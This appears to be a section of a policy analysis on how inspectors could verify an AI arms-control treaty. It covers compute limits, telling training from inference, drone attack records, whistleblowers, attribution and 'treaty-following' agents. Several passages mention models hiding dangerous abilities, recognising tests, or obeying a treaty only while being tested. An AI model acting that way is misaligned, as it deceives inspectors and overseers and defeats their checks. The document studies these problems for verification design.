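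Volkswagen was caught cheating on emissions tests when researchers drove its cars on ordinary roads. Inspectors could check an AI model in a similar way by hiding test tasks among real ones or by studying records of the model's normal work. Either would help, but both would expose customers' data to the inspectors. If the inspectors found no dangerous ability, that would still show only that they couldn't find one with these methods. Finding one would be much stronger evidence, because a model can't easily appear to have a skill it lacks.

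### Use inside a country

If a treaty lets a police force run existing models but not train new ones, inspectors have to tell training from inference, which is the ordinary running of a finished model. The two leave different traces in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software that analyzed these traces identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, the operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the training.

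Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a country runs 10,000 large jobs a year, 20 of which are secret training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 499 innocent jobs. Inspectors could use the software to decide where to look, but not to accuse anyone.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to make training physically difficult. Inspectors would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A model's written answers would fit through the slow links, but the constant updates that chips exchange during training would not. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code, and existing equipment would need only small changes. Better training methods could make this approach less effective. Ansari describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered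 computers that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

None of these checks would reveal how a finished model was being used. Its electricity use would be the same whether police were using it to find a burglar or a dissident. The evidence is in the police records that governments would be least willing to open. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that an AI system trusted by both sides could read such records and report only whether they showed a violation. The two governments would first have to agree on who would build that system.

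For now, inspectors could at least check that each system a ministry had declared matched its hash. When a government uses force at home, there may also be witnesses, who can film an armed drone over a protest, for example. But someone whom software has put on a watch list may never find out. A ban on autonomous police weapons would therefore be easier to check than a ban on surveillance, as long as people could report what they saw without being arrested.

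### Human control of weapons

An inspector who opens up a drone can see its camera, processor, explosive and radio. If it has no radio or cable, nobody can control it after launch. But finding a radio doesn't prove that anybody controls the drone. It might wait for an operator's approval in the morning and then, after a software update or a change of orders, attack on its own in the afternoon.

The Geneva experts' definition helps a little, because a trial can show whether a drone is "capable of" acting alone. But a state could load weaker software for the trial. Inspectors could compare the hash of the tested software with hashes from drones in service, but armies at war change their software often, and few would let foreigners read it. The CCW also has no inspectors.

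A rule requiring human control governs what people do, so the best evidence would be records of their decisions. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed that armies record each attack, including what the operator saw and did. The army would keep the record secret but give a hash of it to a treaty organisation. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would have to produce a record that matched the hash.

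This would make it hard to invent a record afterwards. It wouldn't stop an army from leaving some attacks out, or from having a program approve attacks and recording the approvals as a person's. The recorded times could expose careless approval. For example, an operator who approved 400 attacks in an hour had an average of nine seconds for each.

Wreckage may provide more evidence than inspections. Engineers who recover a drone can sometimes read its software, and a drone that keeps choosing new targets while its radio is jammed is probably operating without human control. But this evidence is available only once the weapon is in use. Limits on how long a weapon may search, or on what kinds of target it may attack, would be easier to check against what the weapon did than a general duty to keep people in control.

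### Inside the laboratory

A clause on internal use covers work that the public never sees, so the people doing that work are the best source of information about violations. To make it safer for them to speak up, MIRI's draft would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, treat retaliation as a breach of the treaty, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear safeguards have no such protections.

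Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within six months is about 39%. If only 20 know, it is about 5%, less than half the 11% required in the simplest model of cheating. A careful government would keep the group small and choose people it trusted, so the real chance could be even lower.

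The Soviet germ weapons programme shows that even a large treaty violation can continue for years before a senior insider reveals it. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and broke a treaty that had been in force since 1975. Western governments suspected a violation, but no senior insider defected until Vladimir Pasechnik did in 1989.

MIRI's draft also provides for the United States and China to interview AI researchers, and lets each researcher's own government oversee the interview. The oversight is meant to prevent misconduct, but a Chinese engineer is unlikely to report a secret project with a Chinese official in the room. Private interviews would produce better evidence, though the engineer might have to explain afterwards what he had said. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

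Logs can show who used a model, when, and what it had permission to do. The company writes the logs, so inspectors would want to check them against hashes taken as events occurred and against power meter readings. Inspectors would also need to interpret the logs correctly, which may be difficult, since OpenAI's own staff misjudged the alert they received before the Hugging Face break-in.

Resident inspectors could learn what was normal at a laboratory. The United States already keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. MIRI's draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations. A company would fear that the auditor would learn its methods, and that fear might be justified, because an auditor can take ideas out of a building more easily than chips.

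A military laboratory would resist even more strongly. For sensitive sites, the draft allows more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. That seems necessary to get any signatures, but the automatic equipment isn't ready, so the most secretive sites would begin with the weakest checks. One solution would be to let inspectors from neutral countries into those sites and have them report only whether they found a violation. The United States and China would both have to trust them, but MIRI's draft assumes that each will insist on checking for itself.

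### Proving who broke the treaty

To retaliate lawfully, a state must show that a breach took place and that the target state was responsible. A company's work generally counts as the state's own only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, so finding a company's chips isn't enough to show that the state was responsible. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a government's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew of an unlawful act there. A state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken view of the facts commits a breach itself.

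Careful attribution can take years. Syrian aircraft dropped chemical weapons on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. An international team that could have named those responsible lost its mandate later that year, after Russia vetoed an extension. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW the power to name those responsible in 2018, and its investigators blamed Syria's air force in April 2020, three years after the attacks. A retaliation clause that required such a finding would be no use to an army under attack. Dropping the requirement would let each side decide for itself, as the gas reservations did.

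For AI, the developer often has the best evidence, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. A treaty could require developers to keep records of what their agents do and to search them within a day when another party reports an attack. The treaty could also make a government's refusal itself a breach. Refusal would not prove the government guilty of the attack, but it would be much easier to establish.

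If a treaty allowed a reserve for retaliation, inspectors would also have to check that nobody was using or expanding it. They could do this fairly well for physical weapons such as drones, by counting them in a locked store, sealing the doors and checking the seals later. But the drones would gradually become obsolete, and their crews would need practice. Each time the army opened the store to update or test the drones, inspectors would have to decide whether it was maintaining the reserve or developing a better weapon.

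A reserve AI model would be almost impossible to verify. Inspectors could seal a drive containing the weights, but they couldn't prove that nobody had kept a copy. They could watch the large data centres where a copy might run, but they would again face the problem of hidden chips. Splitting the key to an encrypted model between several governments would prevent secret use of that file, but not of a copy made before encryption. A state would also hesitate to give a rival a share of the key to its own deterrent. Drafters who allow any retaliation in kind should limit it to weapons that inspectors can count.

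### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Some of this checking might be unnecessary if the AI systems would not break the rules. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy agents that follow orders except when an order would breach a designated treaty. If a general ordered such an agent to attack a hospital's network in breach of the treaty, the agent would refuse. The article argues that states could then make promises that they can't make credibly today, with less intrusive monitoring of the orders they give their agents.

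The proposal depends on the agents interpreting treaties well, either under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention or under special rules written for them. The article recommends that international law treat an agent's acts as those of the state that deploys it, so that a government couldn't blame the software. It doesn't address agents that private companies deploy.

Other governments would still have to confirm that the agents were built this way and that the state had no others. They would need to check hashes, test the agents and search for hidden chips, so the proposal would reduce the work of verification but not eliminate it. An agent might also refuse to violate an agreement only when it recognised that it was being tested. Scher and Thiergart think that developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate agreements after a few years of research, but that this may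 be extremely difficult with more capable systems. Agents would also have to interpret vague clauses. An agent told to respect an exemption for "law enforcement", for example, would have to decide what the term covers, because governments have left it undefined.

| Clause | Evidence | Main gap | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute limit, declared chips | Registers, site visits, power data, re-run jobs | Small hidden runs in large data centres | Site visits now; most technical checks need years |
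| Compute limit, hidden chips | Factory records, satellites, intelligence | Small or disguised sites | Good only for large, undisguised sites |
| Capability definition | Tests and retraining of a copy | Hidden abilities, test recognition, theft of weights | Basic tests now; secure tests not ready |
| Domestic use | Declarations, witnesses, search records | The same model serves permitted and banned uses | Partial for force; poor for surveillance |
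| Autonomous weapons | Attack records, trials, wreckage | Control depends on software and orders | Records proposed, but no inspection system |
| Internal use | Staff reports, interviews, logs, resident inspectors | Loyalty and secrecy | Available now, with uncertain results |
| Retaliation clause | Developers' records, forensic work, seals | Slow attribution and copied models | Partial for weapons; not feasible for models |
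| Treaty-following agents | Hashes and tests of the agents | Undeclared agents without the restriction | Needs research |
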